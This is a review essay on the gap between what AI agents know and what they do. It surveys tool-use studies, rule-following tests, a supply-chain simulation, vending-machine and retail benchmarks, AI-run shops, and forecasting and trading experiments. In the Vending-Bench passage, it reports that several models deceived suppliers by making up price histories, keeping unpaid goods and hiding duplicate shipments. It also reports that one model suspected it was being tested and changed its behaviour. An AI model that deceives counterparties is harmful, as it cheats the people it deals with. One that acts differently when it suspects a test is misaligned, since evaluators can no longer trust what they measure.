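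The written reasoning strongly affected the choice. The researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the choice every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when the probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

### Deciding when to use a tool

Agents constantly have to decide whether to answer directly or use a tool such as a calculator or a search engine. The right choice depends on the model, because a model that can reliably do a sum itself doesn't need a calculator. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore had four small models try each question ten times without a tool. If a model failed even once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that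 question. They then made the tool available and checked whether the model used it.

The models' choices didn't match their needs in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B failed to use it when necessary on 39% of them. An unnecessary calculation mostly wastes time, while a missing one can produce a wrong answer, so the overall mismatch rate combines errors of very different importance.

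Cheng and colleagues also trained probes to detect from a model's internal activity whether it needed the tool. In most of the mismatches, the probe gave the right answer and the model did the opposite. This shows that the model contained information about whether it needed the tool, but it doesn't show that the model could have stated or used that information. The probes were also less accurate on factual questions than on arithmetic.

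In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) first ask a model directly which tools a task needs, without having it do the task. Separately, they let it do the task and record which tools it uses. Their test, KAPRO, has 1,076 tasks, of which 310 require tools throughout, 398 require none and 368 combine both kinds of work. Each case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the stated answer and the action were right. The directional gap is the share of cases with a right answer and a wrong action minus the share with a wrong answer and a right action.

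On tasks that require tools, this gap was 42.58 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the version that reasons first. The results for tasks that require no tools complicate the picture:

| Tasks and version of Qwen3-235B | Both right | Answer right, action wrong | Answer wrong, action right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools required, ordinary | 53.2% | 43.9% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
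| Tools required, reasoning | 92.2% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| No tools required, ordinary | 6.3% | 1.8% | 38.9% | 53.0% |
| No tools required, reasoning | 4.8% | 19.9% | 13.6% | 61.8% |

The ordinary version named the right tools 97% of the time when tools were necessary, but answered correctly only 8% of the time when none were. A model that named a suitable tool for every task would get similar results, so the 97% is poor evidence that this model can distinguish tasks that require tools from tasks that don't.

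The reasoning version also seems to have used tools more readily, whether or not it needed them. It acted correctly in about 95% of the tasks that required tools, up from 55%, but in 18% of those that required none, down from 45%. Much of the fall from 42.58 to 1.96 may therefore come from using tools more often, rather than from acting more consistently on what it knew.

In 38.9% of the tasks that required no tools, the ordinary version named a tool when asked, then correctly did the task without one. Someone who looked only at its actions would credit it with a judgment it hadn't shown. This model's average gap over all three kinds of task is close to zero, at −2.97 points, because large mismatches in opposite directions cancel out.

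Reasoning doesn't reliably close the gap in other models either. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before acting, had a gap of 44.51 points on tasks that required tools. On the mixed tasks, GPT-5 named the right tools but used the wrong ones in 73.6% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.5 did so in 57.3%. GPT-4o had a gap of zero on the same tasks, but only because it got both the naming and the use wrong in 89.4% of cases, and the cases where it got just one right were split evenly between the two. The GPT-5 models' larger gaps therefore partly reflect better knowledge of which tools to use.

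A wrong action in this test doesn't necessarily mean the model failed the task. GPT-5.5 used the expected tools in only about 15% of the mixed tasks, yet it completed 84.8% of them, according to the model that graded the results. For these tasks, KAPRO measures more whether a model chooses tools efficiently than whether it can bring about the outcome.

### Right about every fact and wrong about the action

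Many decisions, unlike naming the right tool, depend on several facts at once. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 and 17 fast systems, like JEV, that don't reason before choosing. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

That range understates how much it helps to read a situation correctly. Strong systems answer all the questions correctly in most situations, so most of their wrong actions will be in those situations even if they rarely choose wrongly there. GPT-6.1 chose the wrong action in about 10% of the situations where it had every fact right and about 30% of those where it had at least one wrong.

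The errors are easier to see in the 1,200 situations that the researchers built. Each situation has four rules, and the system must apply the first one whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. Four of the eight facts in the log are irrelevant to the rules.

JEV made 251 errors when it worked from the log, nearly all of them in situations where it had answered every relevant question correctly. In 125 cases it skipped the first applicable rule and followed a later one whose condition also held. In 103 it acted on a true but irrelevant fact, and in the other 23 it chose the default action even though a rule applied. It never followed a rule whose condition was false. Moving the decisive evidence to the end of the log raised its accuracy by about 8 points, while rewording the observations made no difference. Clef, another fast system, mostly had trouble with irrelevant facts,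 and its accuracy rose by 33 points, to 92.4%, when the researchers removed them. So the same kind of gap can have different causes in different systems, and a fix for one may do little for another.

GPT-6.1, which does reason first, chose wrongly only 26 times when it had all the relevant facts right, compared with more than 240 times for JEV. This may be because reasoning helps a model combine facts, but the two systems differ in many other ways. Reasoning also isn't the only way to close this gap, since Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 99% of the time without it.

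In the household games, a system also has to decide what to do next, such as search for an object or carry it to the sink. JEV made 183 errors in a sample of 644 of these situations. In 41% of the errors, it had every fact right but named the wrong next sub-goal when asked, which is a planning failure rather than a knowing-doing gap. In another 37%, it had the facts right and named the right sub-goal but still chose an action that didn't serve it, which is much closer to a real knowing-doing gap.

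In the customer-service tests, Li and colleagues changed a single entry in a customer's record so that the company's policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B answered every question about the changed records correctly, but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases, depending on the system. Eikos-27B did so in 72% of cases and never changed its action after an irrelevant edit.

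In 141 situations, all 14 of the reasonably accurate fast systems had every fact right but chose the wrong action. Errors scattered at random would have produced no such situations. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of the 141, compared with 88% of all situations. Some of the 141 may be hard, but an overly strict answer key, already a problem in the simulated games, would also make every system fail on the same situations.

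The systems also made each of these choices separately, from a fixed record of what had happened before. A wrong choice lost a system one mark and had no effect on the next question. When an agent runs a business, its earlier decisions affect its later situation, since stock it doesn't order one week will be missing the next.

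## Running a simulated business

In *STOCKTAKE*, the supply-chain simulation by Deb and Krishnan, a model places orders for a European company that imports electronics from Asia. The goal is to keep the total cost over 26 weeks as low as possible. Customers buy about 20 units a week, and goods normally take three weeks to arrive by sea, so the model has to order before the demand is known.

Sea freight normally costs about $4 a unit. Air freight costs $15 and arrives the following week, but the model can fly in at most 20 units a week. Every missed sale costs $20, and every unit in the warehouse or at sea costs $1 a week. A manager who spots trouble early can therefore avoid paying for air freight or losing sales.

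Most of the trouble comes from six conditions that the model can't observe directly:

| Hidden condition | What can go wrong | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Sales rise for a few weeks, or fall and stay low | Noisy sales figures and a noisier forecast |
| Supplier | The cheapest supplier ships half an order, ships nothing or goes out of business | A scorecard that rates the supplier one grade too high |
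| Freight rates | Rates climb to four times the normal level | A noisy price index |
| Port | Congestion or a customs hold delays every arrival by a week | Waiting times for ships |
| Quality | Up to 6% of the goods are defective | A rough inspection grade |
| Canal | The Suez Canal closes, and ships go around Africa | Ship counts, which drop just as sharply in a false alarm |

Each condition changes at random, regardless of what the model does. A number called a seed fixes all the random events in advance, so every player on the same seed faces the same 26 weeks. Deb and Krishnan chose 50 seeds. Some have short, separate problems, some have long port congestion during a rise in demand, and some have three or more problems at once.

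Before each order, the model must write a few sentences explaining its decision. Another model, gpt-5-mini, reads only these sentences and lists which of the six conditions they describe as current problems. Deb and Krishnan compare the lists with the true conditions to measure which conditions the model identified, and use its costs to measure what it achieved.

### A simple rule and a fair reference policy

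To score a run, the researchers compare its cost with the costs of two other policies on the same seed. One is a textbook rule that ignores all the symptoms. Each week, it orders enough to bring the total stock, including goods at sea, up to a fixed level:

$$S = \mu L + z\sigma\sqrt{L} = 20 \times 4 + 1.67 \times 4 \times \sqrt{4} \approx 93$$

Here $\mu$ is the average weekly demand, $\sigma$ is its typical variation, and $L$ is the number of weeks an order has to cover (three at sea and one until the next order). The safety margin depends on $z$, which is set to keep enough stock to meet normal demand about 95% of the time, because a missed sale costs 20 times as much as holding a spare unit for a week. With 10 units in the warehouse and 55 at sea, the rule gives an order of 28.

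The other is the fair reference policy, which receives the same weekly report as the model. For each hidden condition, it keeps a probability for every possible state and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as new symptoms arrive.

Suppose it is sure that the canal was in a warning stage last week. From there, the chance of a real closure is 50% and the chance of a false alarm is 20%, and either one makes this week's ship counts collapse. After a collapse, the probability of a real closure is

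$$P(\text{closure} \mid \text{collapse}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.2} \approx 0.71$$

The policy has to place this week's order before next week's counts settle the question. It draws about 200 possible futures from its probabilities, tries a short list of actions in each and takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

The skill score places the model's cost between those of the two policies:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

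Matching the simple rule gives 0 and matching the reference policy gives 1. On seed 1, the rule spent $9,101, the reference policy averaged $6,932 over 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539:

$$\frac{9{,}101 - 8{,}539}{9{,}101 - 6{,}932} = \frac{562}{2{,}169} \approx 0.26$$

Using the symptoms well was worth $2,169 on this seed, and the model gained about a quarter of that. A model can score above 1 because the reference policy chooses from only a few order sizes and its results depend partly on luck. This happened in 33 of the 196 scored runs.

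### Noticing a problem and dealing with it

Deb and Krishnan finished their runs in July 2026, so they did not test the newest models. Each of the four models faced 283 problems across the 50 seeds.

| Model | Problems named | Average delay in weeks | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds where it spent less than the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
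| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

All four models named most of the problems, usually in the week each began, but their costs were very different. By mean skill, Grok and DeepSeek would have done better to ignore the symptoms and follow the simple rule. DeepSeek beat the rule on more than half of the seeds, but it did so badly on some of the others that its mean was negative.

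Models failed in two opposite ways. On seed 1, congestion blocked the port from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose partway through. Claude Sonnet 5 detected the trouble in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it again ordered nothing by sea because it estimated that the 104 units in transit would last four to five weeks. Those units were delayed by the congestion it had already detected. Weeks 21 to 24 all ended with an empty warehouse and cost between $660 and $823 each. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived after the port cleared.

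DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the reverse on seed 25, where the canal closed for two weeks. It identified the closure in week 4. Within two weeks it had flown in extra units and ordered another 80, although 117 were already on their way. Together, those 197 units would cover nearly ten weeks of normal demand. It identified the canal's reopening in week 6, after it had committed the money. Its skill score on this seed was −1.45.

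The same model can fail in both ways. On each of the nine seeds where Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule, it spent more on air freight than the difference in cost between the two. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption, so the model was mostly overpaying to solve real problems rather than reacting to noise.

GPT-5.4 never ordered an inspection on 63% of the seeds where defective goods got through, although it mentioned the quality problems. Deb and Krishnan take this as a sign that it responded too little, but the missing inspections are weak evidence of failure because, at the game's prices, inspecting a normal week's shipment of 20 units cost more than it saved. An inspection costs $40 and catches about 70% of defects. Even at the worst defect rate, such a shipment has an average of 1.2 defective units, of which an inspection would catch 0.84.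 Catching one saves at most $35, a $15 repair charge plus a $20 missed sale, so an inspection saves at most about $29 on average.

On 87% of the seeds with a price spike, GPT-5.4 also never locked in its freight rate. A lock only fixes the current rate, so the model has to lock it before the spike starts.

### How much of this is a failure to act?

The reference policy uses the true probabilities in the game, such as the 50% and 20% in the canal example, while the models get only a description in words. A model may therefore score below 1 partly because it lacks this information. That can't explain a score below 0, because the simple rule doesn't use symptoms and needs little beyond the average demand, the shipping time and the costs, all of which are in the models' instructions.

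Luck is a smaller concern. Each model played each seed only once, and another attempt could change any single score considerably, but over 50 seeds luck is unlikely to explain the difference between the two best models and the two worst. The order within each pair is less certain, and DeepSeek would rank above Grok by median skill.

The measure of noticing is more lenient than it looks. A model gets credit for naming the right condition, even if it misjudges how severe the problem is or how long it will last. Mentioning a problem once, even late, earns credit for the whole problem. False alarms don't lower the score, so a model that named all six conditions every week would score 100%. Deb and Krishnan also measure how often a model named at least one real problem in the weeks when something was wrong. That share ranges from 69% for DeepSeek to 80% for Grok, with the two better models in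 between.

On seed 1, Claude Sonnet 5 named the problem correctly but seems to have misjudged the size of the demand and the length of the delay, which are errors of state estimation and prediction. Its 104 units would last four to five weeks only if customers bought 21 to 26 a week. A seasonal rise was under way, and customers buy 30 a week on average during such a rise, so the stock would have lasted about three and a half weeks. The model also expected the goods to arrive between weeks 23 and 25, but the congestion held them until week 25.

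It is also hard to judge from stockouts how well the models acted on a correct diagnosis. They ran out of stock in 24% to 34% of the weeks when they had correctly named a problem, and in 34% to 43% of such weeks on the seeds with long congestion. In troubled weeks when they had named no real problem, they ran out only 11% to 19% of the time, probably because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause stockouts. Some shortages also come from orders placed weeks earlier. Sea shipping takes three weeks, so nothing that Claude Sonnet 5 ordered by sea in week 22 could have arrived before week 25. The stockout rate also doesn't measure overspending. Grok ran out least often after a correct diagnosis, but its costs were among the highest.

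So the results don't show that the models knew what to order and then ordered something else. The model in the bandit test had written down which arm to pull, but naming a problem such as port congestion doesn't tell a manager how many units to buy. The ability to name problems can't explain the differences in cost, because Grok named them about as often as GPT-5.4 and handled them far worse. The weakness lies somewhere between naming a problem and placing an order, but the test doesn't separate the effect of misjudging the problem's size from that of choosing badly.

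### Vending machines and a supermarket

Most simulated businesses have no fair reference policy, so their results are harder to interpret. The best-known began as a vending machine in *Vending-Bench* (2025). In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. Its attempts to restock the machine failed, and it concluded that the system had broken down. It sent emails announcing that the business was closing, and later another protesting fees charged after the supposed closure. The collapse took about 18 simulated days and started with a mistake about where the stock was, so it was first of all a failure of state estimation.

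Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of its original test. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Suppliers may go out of business or try to cheat it, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

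Models ended the simulated year with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and around $10,000 a year later, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, and GPT-6 Sol had reached $14,428 (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Newer models in a family don't always earn more than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, about $1,950 less than Opus 5.

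Epoch AI's short guide to the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. But the $63,000 is an estimate of what is possible, not the result of a player who had only the models' information. The best strategy also seems unusual. Wiblin describes it as talking suppliers down until the stock is almost free and selling only high-margin items, such as family-sized bags of Doritos. A model could therefore fall far short of $63,000 by running the business conventionally, not just by running it badly.

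Profits also depend on which tactics a model is willing to use, so a bank balance can't show whether a model failed to find a better deal or declined to lie to get one. Wiblin notes that some recent models earned less because their training discouraged the ruthless tactics that work best in this game. But Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived their suppliers. Opus made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

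Measuring the gap is also harder when a model suspects that it is in a test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes Claude Fable 5.2's year in the simulation. The model recalled the research paper about the simulation, including that each product had a base level of sales, a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a setup, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and came 12th. It knew more about how demand worked than an ordinary player would, but this wasn't enough for a good result. It is unclear whether its suspicions caused the small orders.

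*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with 96 products for 180 days. The agent starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent. It chooses suppliers, sets prices and decides which 40 products to stock. The paper tested seven models and reported each one's best run. Only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed in business for all 180 days. GPT-5.5 finished with a net worth of 24,351, less than it started with, while a rule-based policy reached 131,510.

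This comparison is unfair to the models, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The rule-based policy can read each supplier's true quality and the true effect of each news event, which the models have to infer. It also makes 141 tool calls a day, with no limit on memory or the length of its instructions. Its lead of 107,159 over GPT-5.5 therefore reflects both its access to hidden information and GPT-5.5's poor decisions.

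The models picked the cheapest supplier in 55.6% of their orders and the best-quality one in 21.5%. They may have ignored quality, even though cheap suppliers led to more returns and worse reviews. But they could only estimate quality from return rates and customer ratings, so some may have misjudged it.

Prices allow a fairer comparison, because the models could look up past sales and costs. GPT-5.5 checked all the required information before 97% of its orders and price changes. Its prices were still 17.9% away, on average, from those the researchers estimated would earn the most, and no other model came closer. The researchers based their estimates on records that the models could see, so hidden information can't explain the difference. But GPT-5.5 may have looked up the records without working out the best prices from them.

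The models also acted on very few products. The store sold more than 30 different products a day in the two longest runs, but no model acted on more than eight a day on average, compared with 38 for the rule-based policy. The models missed between 33% and 88% of the chances to respond when a product was selling especially well or had run out. More than half of these runs ended early, and an agent that neglects most of its products can fail even if the decisions it makes are sensible.

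Newer tests are designed to explain results as well as rank them. *AutoVend* (2026) argues that it is hard to tell from final outcomes why an agent succeeded or failed, and describes tests that trace gains and losses to particular actions or score different parts of the business separately. These methods can locate a loss, but showing that the agent could have avoided it still requires comparing the agent with a fair reference policy.

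### Shops with real customers

Andon Labs has also put models in charge of real businesses. One agent, Luna, runs a shop in San Francisco, and another, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for outdoor seating. When Wiblin recorded an account of both in July 2026, the café had sold about $10,400 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report by the news site SFGate that in September the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

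Mona also bought 120 eggs for a café that has no way to cook them. Some of its mistakes might be knowing-doing gaps, but the record doesn't show whether they are. For example, it sometimes missed the ordering deadline, which left the café without coffee or food that day. It may have known the deadline and failed to act on it, or lost track of the date.

Losing money is also weak evidence of bad management. San Francisco rents are high, and most new cafés run by people close within a few years. The natural comparison would be a human manager with the same premises, budget and messages.

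The latest test is shorter and covers more businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each came up with five businesses and ran them without human help. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and a way to take payments, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. The agents could not contact potential customers uninvited, and they had to deliver products within 24 hours. The businesses opened on November 30, 2026. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money:

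| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent the least. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten every one of these businesses, just as the simple ordering rule beat Grok on most seeds. But leaving the money in the bank can never earn a profit, and 77 hours is too short to tell a bad idea from a business that needed more time. Fable's 11 sales may be a better sign of business ability than Astra's smaller loss. Finding out would take longer runs and a record of what each agent expected to sell. An agent's expectations are easier to score in financial markets, because events and prices soon show whether a forecast was right.

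## Forecasting events and making money from the forecasts

On a prediction market, people bet on events such as tomorrow's highest temperature in New York. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents is in effect a forecast that the event has a 70% chance of happening. When a model bets on these markets, researchers can compare how accurate its forecasts were with how much money it made.

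### Catching up with the best human forecasters

In ForecastBench, models estimate the probabilities of events that have not happened yet, so they can't have read the answers. Half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A program generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as stock prices and economic statistics. The test also includes forecasts from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy.

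The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to beat the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. A test for a difference in overall accuracy between that system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference in either direction.

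The human forecasts date from 2024, and the AI systems have mostly answered later questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters also worked largely alone, although teams do better than individuals, and rarely updated their forecasts. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

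The forecasting site Metaculus has more recent human results, because its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance. The margin was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and the professionals beat a team of all 274 bots by 12 points, so only the best systems have caught up.

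Most of these are specialized systems that combine a general model with a harness for research and forecasting. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put general models about six months behind these systems. The best systems are now close to the best people at prediction, at least on questions with a clear answer and a fixed date.

### Copying the market price

Most forecasters on ForecastBench can see a market price for each market question, so they could score well just by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well. ForecastBench converts the Brier score $B$ to a scale on which higher is better:

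$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$$

On ForecastBench, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In August 2026, using the market price as the forecast would have scored 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. ForecastBench also tests some models both with and without the market price. Their median score was 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it, which is still below the 70.9 for using the price itself.

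Dominus then tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because a few of 527 forecasters will do well by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

This comparison is stricter than it sounds because the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, while forecasters saw a price from ten days earlier. The later price was slightly more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). About a quarter of the 273 leaderboard entries did score better than a copy of the older price, though this count isn't adjusted for luck.

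The *Financial Times* got a similar result when it tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices.

### An accurate forecast with no value

Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening, and a model says 70%. No forecaster could do better. But if the contract costs 70 cents, buying it earns nothing on average:

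$$0.70 \times \$1 - \$0.70 = \$0$$

Betting against the event costs 30 cents and pays $1 in 30% of cases, so it also earns nothing on average. With any fee, both bets lose money on average. The forecast is accurate, but a trader can't profit from it because the price already reflects it.

If the true probability is $\pi$ and the price is $q$, a buyer's average profit per contract is $\pi - q$. The model's own forecast doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only because it determines which side the model bets on, and how much. Four cases, all with a true probability of 70%, show how far accuracy and profit can diverge:

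| Forecast | Price | Expected Brier score | Bet | Average profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 cents | 0.210 | None worth making | 0 |
| 70% | 60 cents | 0.210 | For the event | 10 cents |
| 90% | 60 cents | 0.250 | For the event | 10 cents |
| 65% | 68 cents | 0.2125 | Against the event | −2 cents |

The forecast of 90% is badly wrong but makes money, because it is on the same side of the market price as the true probability. The forecast of 65% is much closer to the true probability but loses money. Profit depends on a forecast's relative accuracy, meaning how it compares with the market's forecast, rather than its absolute accuracy, meaning how close it comes to what happens.

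Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, measured both kinds with a test called Prophet Arena. Models gave probabilities for questions from Kalshi, a prediction market, and a fixed rule then placed a $1 bet on each question. With a forecast $p$, a price $q_Y$ for "yes" and a price $q_N$ for "no", the rule buys "yes" if

$$\frac{p}{q_Y} \geq \frac{1-p}{q_N}$$

and "no" otherwise. This picks the side with the higher expected return according to the model.

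On events settled before October 11, 2025, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, about the same as the market's 0.187. But its bets returned 94 cents per dollar. Betting on the market's probabilities returned 90 cents, so GPT-5 may have had a small advantage over the market, though the margins of error overlap.

The rule chose the bets, not GPT-5, so the loss doesn't show that GPT-5 failed to act on good forecasts. The rule must bet on every question, even when the model agrees with the price or the expected return is negative on both sides. It is also very sensitive to small forecasting errors on long shots. Suppose a contract costs 2 cents, the model's forecast is 4% and the true chance is 1%. The rule spends its dollar on 50 contracts, which pay back 50 cents on average. The model's error adds only 0.0009 to its expected Brier score, but the rule loses half of the bet on average.

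### Six models with $10,000 each

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let models place their own bets. From January 12 to March 9, 2026, six models each traded with $10,000 of real money on Kalshi. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the latest prices and a list of its positions. It could search the web, keep notes and trade in a fixed selection of markets, with at most 15% of its account in any one. From February 9, the same models also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for bets.

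| Model | Return on Kalshi | Share of settled Kalshi bets won | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0% (no trades) |

Many of these models lost money because their forecasts weren't accurate enough to beat the other traders, rather than because they failed to turn good forecasts into profit. Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model's first purchase in a market was one of the main drivers of its results. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets were about the weather, and inaccurate weather forecasts caused most of the losses.

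The measure of accuracy is rough, though. It counts a first purchase as accurate if the model bet on the winning side, whatever the price. Someone who buys contracts at 20 cents and wins 30% of the time is wrong on most bets but makes a good profit. GLM-4.7 won less than a third of its settled bets and still lost the least money. With only six models, it is also hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

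Some losses look like trading mistakes. The early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6. Five days later it lost 9% of its account within hours, when several related bets went wrong together. The models also closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the outcome was known, and most lost money on the average early exit. Closing early is expensive because a contract that costs 50 cents to buy may sell for only 48.

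Losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. The paper gives an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but this looks too high. Its other figures imply that the average Kalshi account fell by about 12% from February 14 to March 9, so the accounts would have had to lose another 12% in the five days before February 14. The losses on Kalshi were still much larger than those on Polymarket.

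The models may have chosen better markets when they could search for them, or Polymarket's prices may have been more favorable. Zhang and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Betting less would also reduce losses, and Grok 4.1 Fast broke even by making no trades. Leaving the money alone would have matched or beaten every model on both exchanges, and the same was true of Andon Labs' 15 small businesses.

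### One set of forecasts, five ways to bet

A cleaner way to study the use of forecasts is to keep the forecasts the same and change only the betting policy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, did this with old forecasts from Raven-Agent, their own trading system on Polymarket. They applied five policies to the same forecasts and prices:

| Policy | Bets | Total staked | Return |
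|---|---|---|---|
| Bet $10 whenever the forecast is above the price | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| Make the same bets, but stake more where the forecast is further above the price | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| Bet $10 only if the forecast is more than 5 points above the price | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| Bet $10 after checking for old data, low confidence, thin trading and too much money on one event | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
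| Make the same checks, but set the stake with a cautious version of the Kelly rule | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The Kelly rule gives the share of a trader's money that would make it grow fastest in the long run if the forecast were right:

$$f = \frac{p - q}{1 - q}$$

In March 2026, for example, Raven-Agent estimated an 82% chance that crude oil would not reach $100 by the end of the month. A contract on that outcome cost 34.6 cents. The full Kelly stake would have been (0.82 − 0.346)/(1 − 0.346), or about 72% of the account. Because the forecast may be wrong, the system stakes a quarter of that, 18%, and applies further limits.

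The first two policies made the same bets with the same total amount of money, but the first lost 11% and the second lost 56%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. When such a poor forecaster strongly disagrees with the market, the market is usually right. The second policy lost more because it put the most money on the forecasts that disagreed most with the market.

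The profit in the last row is weaker evidence. It comes from 42 bets by the researchers' own system, some of which had not settled. A larger set of 132 bets with equal stakes returned 5.9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.5% to 16.1%, so the true return may be zero or negative.

The experiment shows that someone who sees only a trading loss can't tell how much of it came from the forecasts. A better policy can also limit the damage from bad forecasts, partly by declining to bet. The policies tested were fixed rules in ordinary code, so the results don't show how well a language model would choose its own stakes.

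### Remembering the stock market and failing to beat it

Stocks add another difficulty, because a trader can make money in a rising market without any skill at choosing them. Researchers therefore look for alpha, the return left after subtracting what the trader would have earned from exposure to the market and to broad investment styles, such as buying fast-growing companies.

Old market data create a second problem, since a model may have memorized what happened. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, found that one model recommended a Chinese company as a "defensive blue-chip" when given the stock's code. Given the same numbers without the code, it did not trade in any of the 25 trials. They then tested ten leading models on Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026, hiding codes and dates. Market and style exposure explained most of the returns. One model had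 alpha close to zero, and the other nine had negative alpha.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran a similar test on US stocks, called rta-bench-1. Six models traded 56 large companies in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Every fifth trading day, a model received prices, indicators and recent headlines and decided what to buy and sell. Wang calculated each run's alpha with a regression on its daily returns:

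$$r_t - r^f_t = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 S_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 W_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The left side is the agent's return minus the return on safe government debt. $M$ is the market's return above the same safe rate, $S$ is the difference in return between small companies and the market, $G$ is that between growth stocks and the market, and $W$ is that between recent winners and losers. The $\beta$ values measure the agent's exposure to each, and $\varepsilon$ is the daily variation that the exposures don't explain. $\alpha$ is the average return that remains.

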